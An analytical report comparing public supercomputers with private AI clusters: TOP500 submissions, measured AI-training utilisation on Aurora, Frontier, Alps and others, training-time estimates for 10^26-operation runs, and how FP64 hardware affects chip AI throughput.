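Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the 500 machines that "happened to submit" HPL results. Some government machines are missing too. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) gives estimated double-precision peaks of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflop/s for two older Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A, which China never officially submitted.

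An HPL run takes up the whole machine. A single run might take only a few hours, but a good score generally requires days of tuning and repeated attempts. Laboratories can often do this before a machine opens to its users, as Argonne did with Aurora, but a company usually wants to use its chips as soon as they are installed. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion by March 2025, or nearly $5 million a day if it lasts four years.

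A company would gain little from running HPL on its private cluster. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls doing so a distraction for the owners of these clusters. Potential customers can learn almost nothing from a high score about how fast a cluster trains models. Running HPL could even make a new cluster look weak, because Dongarra and Luszczek note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are slower than the earlier Hopper generation in 64-bit arithmetic, which HPL uses.

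Another drawback of a TOP500 entry is that it discloses details of the machine. It names the chip and the network and gives a core count, from which competitors can work out the number of chips. It also gives a measured speed, which shows how well the chips work together over the network. Disclosure probably matters more to some companies than to others. Musk has announced the number of chips in Colossus, so secrecy about size can hardly be why that machine isn't on the list.

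Poor performance doesn't explain the private machines' absence either. The H100s and H200s in Colossus 1 have a combined double-precision peak of about 13 exaflop/s. At the 66% of peak that Microsoft's Eagle achieves with H100s, they would score almost 9 exaflop/s, four times LineShine's result. A cluster of that size might well be less efficient than Eagle, but it would beat LineShine if it reached just 17% of its peak. The world's fastest machine by the TOP500's own measure is therefore probably one that has never appeared on the list.

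Eagle, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, is the main exception to the companies' absence. It scored 561.2 petaflop/s on HPL and ranked fifth in November 2025, but has since slipped to seventh. Microsoft rents out computers for scientific and engineering work, so a high rank on a list that such customers read is useful advertising. TOP500 (2026) gives a power figure for every machine in the top ten except Eagle. Microsoft has no entry of similar rank for its newer sites, including Fairwater Atlanta, which has more than 50 times Eagle's estimated 16-bit throughput.

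*State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) names Nvidia, SoftBank, the cloud company Nebius and the translation company DeepL among the owners of other AI installations lower on the list. Two more company machines are in the top ten, but both belong to the Italian energy group Eni. The TOP500 therefore includes company systems, but not the companies' largest AI clusters.

### The fewest new machines since 1993

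ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026) reports that the November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The fastest newcomer, HANGANG in South Korea, entered in twelfth place with 342.6 petaflop/s. The combined score of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, and HANGANG's score was equal to about two-fifths of that increase. At Eagle's efficiency, Colossus 1 would raise the list's combined score by nearly half.

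According to Открытые системы, the organisers link the low turnover to a shift towards AI "factories" and systems that serve many users instead of setting records. The journal also cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, writes that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware.

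This explanation is plausible, but the list can't confirm it, because the number of entries would fall whether owners were building fewer machines or just submitting fewer. Morgan complains that systems from cloud providers and telecoms companies, mainly in China, have long skewed the list although they do no real scientific computing. If those companies lost interest, turnover would drop without any change in what laboratories buy. Morgan also blames slow growth in supercomputing on budgets more than on technology. This fits the organisers' account, since competition from AI companies can raise chip prices, so that a fixed budget buys fewer chips.

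### The case for a double-precision ranking

The TOP500 has good reasons to keep HPL rather than switch to an AI benchmark. The list serves people who run simulations, which mostly need 64-bit precision. LineShine's first place is informative for these users, and a ranking by 16-bit speed would mislead them.

HPL has also changed little since 1993, so its results form a continuous record of more than three decades. AI benchmarks change too quickly to provide one. MLPerf added DeepSeek-V3 and another new model in June 2026 because developers had moved to different kinds of model, and times for one model can't be compared with times for another. HPL-MxP is more stable, but the FP8 problem shows that a score can easily double when the rules don't specify the number format.

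A better objection to HPL is that it poorly represents simulations that spend most of their time waiting for memory. A benchmark called HPCG imitates these programs by solving equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine leads with 22.00 petaflop/s, 1% of its HPL score. Japan's older Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but scores 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG, close to El Capitan's 17.41. For many scientists this would be the more useful ranking, though it also measures double precision. Like the other benchmarks, HPCG is voluntary, and JUPITER had not entered as of June 2026.

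## AI training runs on public supercomputers

Real training runs are the most direct evidence of how much AI work a public supercomputer can do. *AERIS* reports 10.21 exaflop/s for a weather model on nearly all of Aurora, which seems to be the highest speed so far. Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, averaged less than a tenth of that on Alps, a Swiss machine with the same type of Nvidia chip as JUPITER. But the Aurora figure comes from a brief test, while the Apertus run lasted about three months and produced a finished model.

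Researchers usually calculate the number of operations in a training run from the size of the model, instead of counting them on the chips, and divide by the training time to get delivered throughput. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. *Apertus* (2025) gives a slightly higher total, 6.74 × 10^24.

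The published percentages are calculated in different ways. Many programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not count this repeated work. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) used recomputation and checked their formula against operations measured on a chip, so their figures probably include the repeated work. If so, excluding it would lower their figures by about a quarter.

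### Short tests of speed

Early large-model tests on Frontier were deliberately brief. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model with a trillion parameters reached 32% of peak in a ten-step run. Models with 22 billion and 175 billion parameters reached 38% and 36%. The team was looking for efficient settings and did not try to finish training any of the models. The trillion-parameter test used 4% of Frontier and delivered 0.19 exaflop/s. At that speed, training the model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 20 years.

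Singh and colleagues ran ten steps per test and averaged the last eight. When they increased the number of accelerators on Frontier from 4,096 to 16,384, throughput rose only by a factor of 2.4. The table counts each MI250X as one accelerator, not two.

| Test | Machine | Parameters | Accelerators | Share of machine | Delivered (exaflop/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 1 trillion | 1,536 | 4% | 0.19 | 32% |
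| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 80 billion | 4,096 | 10% | 0.57 | 36% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 320 billion | 16,384 | 42% | 1.38 | 22% |
| Singh and colleagues | Alps | 60 billion | 6,144 | 57% | 1.42 | 23% |
| *AERIS* | Aurora | 40 billion | 60,480 | 95% | 10.21 | 37% |
| *AERIS* | Aurora | 80 billion | 49,920 | 78% | 5.27 | 23% |

The table's percentages for Aurora use the peak of 458 teraflop/s per GPU that *AERIS* lists. The paper's percentages are slightly higher, at 38.4% and 24%, which implies a divisor of about 440 teraflop/s.

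Aurora's 37% also overstates its advantage over Frontier's 22%. It is measured against 458 teraflop/s, which already seems to account for the power limit that slows Aurora's chips, while AMD's figure for Frontier's chip has no such adjustment. Against the 734 teraflop/s that Aurora's chips would reach at full clock speed, its result would be 23%.

A full training run of the weather model would take about 15 hours at the speed of the 40-billion-parameter test. It would need roughly 5.5 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the number used to train Apertus.

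### Models trained to completion

Apertus is the largest completed run on a public machine for which good figures exist. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that it used over 6 million GPU-hours in about three months. That is an average of about 2,800 GPUs, although the run used up to 4,096 at a time. Its 6.74 × 10^24 operations work out to about 32% of peak for those GPU-hours and an average of 0.87 exaflop/s over the whole period. All of Alps has a 16-bit peak of 10.6 exaflop/s, so Switzerland's flagship AI project used about 8% of the machine's theoretical capacity.

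In 2026 the same project trained its models further, mainly to handle images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives unusually complete records, including the total running time of every phase. The 70-billion-parameter model ran at 20–33% of peak when running normally, but averaged only about 17% over all the time spent on its three main phases. *Apertus 1.5* attributes the difference to starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model lost almost no time to these causes.

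| Model | Machine | GPUs | Tokens | Operations | Utilisation when running steadily | Utilisation over all counted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | up to 4,096 | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | about 33% | about 32% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps | 2,048 | 2 trillion more | 9 × 10^23 | 20–33% | about 17% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Alps | 1,024 | 4 trillion more | 2 × 10^23 | 27–30% | about 27% |
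| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 1,536 | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | not reported | not reported |

The language models completed on Aurora are much smaller. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Intel researchers trained on 4 trillion tokens each, using 2.4% of the machine's nodes. The larger, Mula-7B-A1B, has 7 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion for each token, because it sends the token to only a few of its specialised parts, called experts. Training it took about 1/200 of the operations that Apertus needed.

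The Intel team also started training a model with 220 billion parameters but stopped after 100 billion tokens, because it only wanted to show that the method worked. Training kept about 90% of its speed per GPU when the team went from 192 GPUs to 6,144. This figure doesn't measure utilisation, because a program that runs slowly on a few GPUs can still scale perfectly.

Smaller projects on other European machines report lower figures. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives a median of 19–21% for small Turkish legal models on H100s in Spain's MareNostrum 5. The figure for Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, may be much lower. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours on the Jean Zay machine and a corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens. One pass through that corpus would take about 10^23 operations, or 5% of what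 the chips could perform at peak in those hours. The hours may include tests and failed attempts as well as the final run.

No comparable utilisation figure seems to be public for El Capitan. Its HPL-MxP score, at 38% of peak, is the nearest substitute.

### Utilisation in company runs

The best-documented company results are older and higher. Singh and colleagues list MegaScale, a system that reached 55% on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, and a Google test that reached 45% on about 50,000 TPUs. Nvidia's Megatron-LM software reached 52% on 3,072 A100s. These are also benchmark figures, so they do not measure the time a complete run would lose to failures.

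Some of the difference comes from the generation of chip. Singh and colleagues reached 48.5% on 4,096 A100s in Perlmutter, the smaller machine at Berkeley. That is much closer to the company results than anything on Frontier or Alps. A100s do not guarantee such a figure, though, as *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a best of 31% for a language model trained on them.

More recent utilisation figures from outside the public laboratories are also lower. *AsyncHZP* (2025) reports 34% or 40% for a 9-billion-parameter model, depending only on how the software divides the work among chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for a model trained on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. Each B300 still delivered about 470 teraflop/s when running steadily, compared with about 175 for an A100 in the MegaScale test. Utilisation fell because peak speed increased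 faster than the rest of the system improved. It fell for the same reason between Frontier and El Capitan on HPL-MxP.

Low utilisation is therefore not unique to public machines. The Apertus run reached 32%, which is higher than the B300 run and somewhat lower than the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for companies. A difference of this size can change training time by a quarter, but it can't explain a 33-fold gap in throughput.

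### Moving data between chips

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so a training program divides the work in several ways at once:

- With tensor parallelism, several chips each compute part of every layer. They have to combine their results after each layer, so they need very fast links.
- With pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results along like stations on an assembly line. Each step runs down the line and then back up it, so chips near the far end are idle at the beginning and end of the step, while those near the front have to wait in the middle.
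- With data parallelism, several copies of the whole model process different text. At the end of each step they average their proposed adjustments, which means exchanging a huge amount of data across the machine.

Data move much more slowly between nodes than within them. Dash and colleagues describe links of 200 gigabytes per second between the two dies of a Frontier accelerator, 100 between accelerators, and 25 between nodes, so they advise keeping tensor parallelism within a node. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports that keeping more of the traffic local gave 71% more throughput per GPU than ZeRO++, a method that already reduces communication. The test used at most 192 accelerators, so the network slowed Frontier's chips even in quite small jobs.

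Newer public machines have much faster chips but not always a faster network. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that JUPITER and Alps have 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second of network bandwidth for each GPU. Perlmutter has the same amount per GPU, but its A100 GPUs are less than a third as fast at arithmetic. At peak arithmetic speed, the network can carry 80 bytes per million operations on Perlmutter, 65 on Frontier and only 25 on Alps and JUPITER. Aurora has eight network ports for six GPUs, which gives about 73 bytes.

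Singh and colleagues ran the same program with the same 40-billion-parameter model on three of these machines, each time with 4,096 A100s, GH200s or MI250X dies. As a share of what each chip achieves on plain matrix multiplication, the results were:

| Machine | Network bytes per million peak operations | Share of achievable speed |
|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | 80 | 54% |
| Frontier | 65 | 58% |
| Alps | 25 | 33% |

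The machine with by far the least network capacity relative to its arithmetic speed performed by far the worst. Network capacity is probably not the whole reason, since Apertus later reached about 40% by the same measure on Alps, after its engineers combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones and fixed a fault in the network software that delayed control messages.

Company clusters tend to have more network bandwidth. Nvidia's standard eight-GPU H100 server has a 400-gigabit port for each GPU, twice JUPITER's bandwidth per GPU. The systems differ even more in how many chips share a fast local link. JUPITER and Alps join four GPUs in a node, and each GPU can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other three combined. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack common in the newest company sites, joins 72 GPUs at about 900 gigabytes per second each. A program can then use tensor parallelism or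 exchange tokens between experts across dozens of chips without using the slower network.

Even so, a job on 100,000 GPUs would span nearly 1,400 such racks, so companies still need a network between them. They also face a limit that no network removes. Dash and colleagues spread one copy of their trillion-parameter model over 512 dies, with 64 pipeline stages. For a simple pipeline with p stages that handles m small batches per step, the ratio of idle to useful time is:

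(p − 1) ÷ m

With 1,600 small batches per copy, the ratio of idle time to working time is 63 ÷ 1,600, or 4%. Frontier has room for 154 such copies, and if each processed 1,600 text samples, a single step would cover about 500 million tokens. Dash and colleagues warn that very large steps can make training diverge, and the largest they knew of in an open model was about 16 million tokens, or 8,000 samples. Divided among 154 copies, that is about 52 samples each, which raises the ratio to 63 ÷ 52, so the chips would spend more time idle than working.

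Better pipeline schedules reduce this loss, and developers can choose a different split. But adding chips to a single run eventually yields little, and a company with several times as many chips reaches that point sooner. The Aurora results also show the effect of step size: the 40-billion-parameter weather model reached 38% by the paper's count with 1,960 samples per step, while the 80-billion-parameter version reached 24% with 260.

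### Software and power

Training on AMD and Intel chips takes extra work because most training software is written for Nvidia chips. To run one common package on Frontier, Dash and colleagues converted its Nvidia-specific code, turned off a feature that compiles code during the run, and worked with AMD on AMD versions of several missing libraries. FlashAttention, one of the routines they adapted, raised throughput by up to 30%.

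Even a simple program runs well below the advertised speed on Frontier. Singh and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a single GPU die and reached 65% of peak, compared with 90% on an A100. For the GH200, they cite an Nvidia figure of 82%. This shortfall lengthens training as much as a slow network would, but software may not be the cause, since power limits can also slow a chip during heavy matrix work.

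A test on LUMI, a Finnish machine with the same AMD chips as Frontier, suggests that training loses a lot of time within each node. Raffi and colleagues compared a real training program on a single node with a simplified model that assumes each calculation runs as fast as the chip's arithmetic or memory allows. The real program took about 2.5 times as long as the model predicted, even though no data crossed the network between nodes.

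On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues replaced the standard code for mixture-of-experts models and made training 1.35 to 1.71 times as fast. They also found it faster to send every token to every GPU in a group than to send each token only where it was needed. The simpler pattern moves more data, but Intel's communication library probably handles it more efficiently.

Coles and colleagues traced random crashes on Alps to a faulty Nvidia library that compiles code for the GPU. The chance of a crash rose with the number of GPUs, and large jobs almost always failed at startup. A separate fault in the Linux kernel crashed nodes during long runs. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the latest kernel approved for Alps still had the fault. Companies that use Nvidia chips run much of the same software and can encounter the same faults, although a company with one main type of job can choose software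 to suit that job alone.

Power also limits the GH200s in Alps. The centre caps each module at 660 watts, including its CPU and memory, and *Apertus 1.5* notes that the GPU can't reach its nominal 989 teraflop/s under that cap. The reported utilisation therefore somewhat understates how well the program used the power available to it. Engineers recovered some speed by shifting power from the memory to the arithmetic cores.

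### Storage and failures

A training run constantly reads data and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 takes about 1.2 terabytes. The parameters take up 132 gigabytes, and the rest, nearly 90% of the total, is other information the program needs to continue training.

During the first Apertus run, throughput varied widely even when the settings stayed the same. Coles and colleagues found that the largest remaining cause was interference on the shared file system, where unrelated jobs slowed the reading of training data. Moving the data to solid-state storage made throughput much steadier. During the second project, backups of the disks that held the training data also slowed the run. A company cluster can have badly arranged storage too, but its engineers don't have to work around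 jobs from outside users.

Larger jobs fail more often because one broken node can stop all the others. Vooturi and colleagues keep spare nodes in each job so that the program can replace a failed one and restart. They also check every GPU for invalid numbers, since a faulty node may keep running and spoil the model. The program alternates between two checkpoints so that one is always intact, even if a crash occurs while saving.

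Restarting does not immediately restore full speed. On Alps, a limit in the network software once cut throughput about tenfold, but only after the program had loaded a checkpoint. The B300 run's drop from 21% to 18% shows that restarts also waste time on the newest hardware. The problem should be worse on Colossus, which has about 50 times as many GPUs as the Apertus run used at its largest, unless its hardware is much more reliable.

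### Time limits and shared machines

Public centres usually divide their machines among many users by limiting the size and length of jobs. On LUMI, the standard limit of 1,024 nodes forced the weather-model team to shorten its pipeline. The Apertus training software monitors how much time its job has left, saves a checkpoint shortly before the end, and continues in the next job. The main training of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took 101 jobs, averaging about seven hours each. Failures ended some of these jobs early, so the time limit only partly explains the number of jobs.

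Sharing a supercomputer reduces the number of chips available to a training run more than it reduces utilisation. Lucie used roughly 5% of the yearly capacity of Jean Zay's H100s. For about two weeks in the middle of the Apertus 1.5 project, another job needed all of Alps, so training continued only on nights and weekends. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes a weather model trained on JUPITER by a team with access to about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes, an unusually large share. JUPITER was still in the last stage of installation at the time.

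Other users can slow a job even when they don't take any of its chips, because they share the network. On both Perlmutter and Alps, Singh and colleagues saw large differences between identical runs, some of them even while they had the whole machine reserved. The Apertus team caused problems for others while collecting images from the web. Its repeated requests to blocked sites led internet providers to blacklist an address that the whole centre shared, and the team had to pause the collection until it had built a better filter.

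Companies have fewer users to satisfy, but they also divide their clusters, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2. A company can still give its most important run tens of thousands of chips for months, while Apertus was trained on at most 4,096.

### How long a run of 10^26 operations would take

A run of 10^26 operations is about 15 times the size of the Apertus run. At 35% utilisation, all of El Capitan would need:

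10^26 ÷ (43.7 × 10^18 × 0.35) = 6.5 million seconds, or 76 days

The next table repeats this for other machines and then replaces the 35% with measured values. Aurora's value is the actual speed of the weather model on 95% of the nodes. JUPITER has no published figure for a language model, so its range comes from the two 70-billion-parameter Apertus runs, which used almost the same chips. The range for the first Colossus goes from the 20% that the Turkish models reached on H100s to the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume. The range for Colossus 2 comes from the B300 run.

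| Whole machine | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Days at 35% | Measured or borrowed utilisation | Days at that utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 43.7 | 76 | none published | – |
| Aurora | 29.2 | 113 | 37% on 95% of nodes | 113 |
| JUPITER | 23.7 | 140 | 17–32% | 153–287 |
| Frontier | 15.1 | 219 | 22–36% | 213–348 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 198 | 17 | 20–40% | 15–29 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,460 | 2.3 | 18–21% | 3.8–4.4 |

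If El Capitan performed as poorly as Frontier did in its largest test, it would need 120 days instead of 76. Frontier itself could need well over a year if that test's 22% includes repeated work. The figures for the largest machines are also optimistic because nobody has shown that one training run can use all of Colossus 2 efficiently.

El Capitan ordinarily limits jobs to 4,150 nodes and 24 hours. Within those limits, the run would take about 203 days at 35% utilisation, split into more than 200 consecutive jobs. At the average speed of the Apertus run, it would take more than three and a half years. A project's share of the machine therefore affects training time far more than whether utilisation is 25% or 35%.

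Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. El Capitan, Aurora or JUPITER could therefore do the arithmetic for such a model's final training within a year, if one project had the whole machine. El Capitan and JUPITER could be faster with FP8. However, the way public machines normally operate doesn't permit such a run, and computing power alone would not give a laboratory the companies' data or methods.

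### Experiments, reinforcement learning and serving

The final training run uses only part of the computing needed to develop a model. The Swiss centre allotted the Apertus 1.5 project 9 million GPU-hours, and the recorded training runs used about 2 million. The 9 million excludes idle time and related projects, so most of the difference probably went to tests, evaluation and later stages of training. At the same ratio of 4.5 to 1, a model whose final run took 76 days on El Capitan would occupy the machine for about 340 days in total. The ratio is a rough guide because Apertus 1.5 started from an existing model, which made its main training runs much smaller than training from scratch. A company that tries many new methods could need a higher ratio.

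A single training decision can require many experiments. To decide how to use images and worked-out reasoning in one stage of training, the Apertus team compared four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. It trained two of them three times each to measure chance variation, which brought the total to eight runs. It then took three models, either from these runs or already existing, and trained each one separately on mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, which added nine runs. Companies also have to test changes before risking them in an expensive run, and they can run more tests if they have more spare chips.

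Reinforcement learning adds a different type of work because many of the chips spend their time generating text. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus produced roughly a million attempts, and its test scores were still rising when the run ended. The team left out tasks that required outside tools because the servers for those tools could not keep up, a problem that more GPUs alone would not have solved.

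The stages after initial training can take little compute. One such stage, which trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on preferred answers, took less than 12 hours on 576 GPUs, under 0.5% of the GPU-hours of the model's main training phases. Developers of advanced reasoning models and agents probably use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which a count of operations in initial training would omit.

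Serving a finished model takes computing power for as long as people use it. A public laboratory that publishes its model has an advantage here, because others can run it. In September 2026, five outside providers were already serving the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5. A company that sells access to a private model has to own or rent all the chips its customers need, so some of the capacity at the largest sites is for work that public machines never have to do.

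## Double precision: its cost in chip design and the tests of emulating it

El Capitan's chips match the H100 at 16 bits. This contradicts, at least for El Capitan, the simplest form of a common explanation for the gap, which is that laboratories buy chips whose double-precision (FP64) hardware takes up silicon that could have done AI arithmetic. But those chips might have been faster still without their FP64 units. Comparisons between similar chips suggest that a moderate amount of FP64 hardware reduces 16-bit and 8-bit throughput little or not at all, while a very large amount, as in AMD's forthcoming MI430X, seems to reduce it a lot.

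### FP64 and AI speeds, chip by chip

The table lists the manufacturers' peak rates in teraflop/s, without sparsity. The last column is the 16-bit rate divided by the chip's fastest native FP64 rate.

| Chip | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, matrix units | 16-bit | FP8 | 16-bit ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 47.9 | 95.7 | 383 | not supported | 4 |
| Intel GPU Max | 52 | none | 839 | not supported | 16 |
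| AMD MI300A | 61.3 | 122.6 | 981 | 1,961 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 40 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 63 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 32 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,500 | 5,000 | about 1,900 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | emulated only | 4,000 | 17,500 | 121 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | not published | not published | not published | – |

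Intel's row shows the nominal design speed. Aurora's chips run at a little over half of that in both formats, so the ratio hardly changes. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in Nvidia's large racks, and the versions for ordinary servers are about 10% slower. Nvidia lists 100 teraflop/s of FP64 for a rack of 72 B300s, or 1.4 per chip, while Lockwood gives 1.2 or 1.3 depending on the version. For Rubin, Nvidia also advertises 200 teraflop/s of FP64 matrix multiplication, which the chip reaches by emulation. The MI430X figure is a projection, since AMD does not expect the chip to be available until 2027.

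The ratio of low-precision to FP64 throughput has grown greatly, though not steadily. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) lists it as 16 for Nvidia's A100, 29.5 for the H100 and 125 for the B200, all labelled as without sparsity. However, the H100 and B200 figures match the sparse rates, and the dense rates give 14.8 and 62.5. On dense rates, the ratio stayed about the same from the A100 to the H100, quadrupled with the B200 and rose another thirtyfold with the B300. It fell with Rubin because Nvidia restored most of the lost FP64 throughput.

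AMD also shifted its chips from FP64 toward lower precision, a little later. Its MI300X and MI355X both have fast FP64, but the specifications in AMD's brochure imply that each compute unit in the newer MI355X does half as many FP64 matrix operations per clock cycle and twice as many 16-bit ones. The MI455X goes much further. The accelerators in today's exascale machines all predate this shift, and their ratios of 16-bit to FP64 throughput range from 4 to 16.

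### What Nvidia gained by removing FP64

Nvidia's B200 and B300 are the closest thing to a controlled experiment. According to Nvidia, each has two dies with a total of 208 billion transistors, and both use the same manufacturing process.

| Dense peak per chip | B200 | B300 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (teraflop/s) | 40 | 1.3 | −97% |
| 8-bit integers (trillion operations/s) | 5,000 | 165 | −97% |
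| 16-bit (teraflop/s) | 2,500 | 2,500 | none |
| FP8 (teraflop/s) | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| FP4 (teraflop/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| Exponentials (trillion/s) | 5 | 10.7 | +114% |
| Maximum power (watts) | 1,200 | 1,400 | +17% |

Nvidia removed nearly all the FP64 hardware from the B300, but the chip is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits or in FP8, the formats that matter most for training. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) compares a dense FP8 figure for the B200 with a sparse one for the B300, so the apparent rise from 4.5 to 10 petaflop/s does not contradict this.

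The B300's gains were in FP4 and in exponentials, which language models use in their attention layers. Nvidia says the faster exponentials can double the speed of those layers, so the B300 improved more for AI than its peak rates show. But the space for these additions came from the 8-bit integer units as well as the FP64 units, and the chip also draws more power. Cutting the FP64 units alone would therefore probably have produced less than the actual 50% gain in FP4.

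The experiment suggests how large the effect of removing FP64 could be. If it had made every chip in El Capitan 50% faster at 16 bits, the machine would have 4.5% of Colossus 2's throughput instead of 3%. The experiment doesn't prove that the freed silicon was useless for FP8, because Nvidia might have been able to raise FP8 throughput instead.

AMD's MI355X is further evidence that fast FP64 need not slow down AI arithmetic. It matches the B300's 16-bit and FP8 speeds to within 1%, has the same memory capacity, memory bandwidth and maximum power, and is about 60 times as fast in FP64. It is much slower only in FP4, at two-thirds of the B300's speed. AMD gets some advantage from a newer manufacturing process, so these two chips are less closely matched than Nvidia's two.

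### El Capitan's chip and AMD's next generation

The comparison between El Capitan's MI300A and the H100 is harder to interpret. The MI300A has 146 billion transistors, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI300A APU Enters Volume Production*, and the H100 has 80 billion. The two chips are almost equally fast at 16 bits, but the MI300A is 1.8 times as fast at FP64, which matches the ratio of the transistor counts. That match alone does not show that AMD used the extra transistors for double precision.

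The MI300A devotes some of its silicon to 24 CPU cores and a 256-megabyte cache. The MI300X, a related chip with more GPU circuitry in place of the CPU cores, reaches 1,307 teraflop/s at 16 bits, so including the CPU cores reduced the MI300A's potential AI throughput by about a quarter. The MI300X is 32% faster than the H100 at 16 bits, even though it is also 2.4 times as fast in FP64. Combining a CPU and GPU in one package therefore clearly reduced El Capitan's AI speed, whereas any reduction from supporting FP64 is hard to detect.

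The trade-off is much larger in AMD's next two chips, the MI430X and MI455X, which belong to the same family and each have 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The MI430X has 58 times the FP64 speed of the MI455X, but its FP4 rate is 9.2 petaflop/s, less than a quarter of the 40.3 petaflop/s that AMD specifies for the MI455X.

AMD hasn't published the MI430X's 16-bit or FP8 speed. Its FP4 speed is slightly below that of the older MI355X, so AMD may have kept roughly the same matrix units. If the ratios between the formats' speeds are also the same as on the MI355X, the MI430X would reach about 2.3 petaflop/s at 16 bits and 4.6 in FP8, or about 46% and 23% of the MI455X's speeds. A smaller chip could explain part of the difference, but AMD hasn't published the MI430X's transistor count either.

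These comparisons probably disagree because the chips differ in FP64 throughput. The B200 had 40 teraflop/s, the MI355X has 79, and the MI430X is to have 288. Designing for double precision explains little of the present exascale machines' lag in AI throughput, but it could hold back machines that use the MI430X much more.

### The roofline model and a worked example

How much science loses when a chip has little FP64 depends on how much arithmetic each program does per byte of data. The roofline model estimates this from two limits. A chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate, and it can't process data faster than memory delivers them. The highest possible speed is the lower of:

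- the peak arithmetic rate
- memory bandwidth × operations per byte

The two limits are equal at the ridge point, which is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits a program that does fewer operations per byte than this, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

Take a seven-point stencil, a common kernel in simulations of heat and fluids. (A kernel is a short routine that does much of a program's work.) It updates each point in a three-dimensional grid from the point's own value and those of its six neighbours. A simple version adds the neighbours together, which takes five additions. It multiplies their sum by one constant and the point's own value by another, then adds the two results. The total is eight operations. If the chip keeps nearby values in its cache, each update needs one 8-byte number from memory and writes one back:

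8 operations ÷ 16 bytes = 0.5 operations per byte

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses the same value. On a B300 with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the memory could support 4 teraflop/s, but the FP64 units reach only 1.3 teraflop/s. The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using their ordinary FP64 units because a stencil in its usual form is not a matrix multiplication.

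| Chip | FP64 peak (teraflop/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Stencil speed (teraflop/s) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300A | 61.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 2.7 | memory |
| H100 | 34 | 3.35 | 10.1 | 1.7 | memory |
| B200 | 40 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | memory |
| B300 | 1.3 | 8 | 0.16 | 1.3 | arithmetic |
| Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 | 11.0 | memory |
| MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 | 5.0 | arithmetic |
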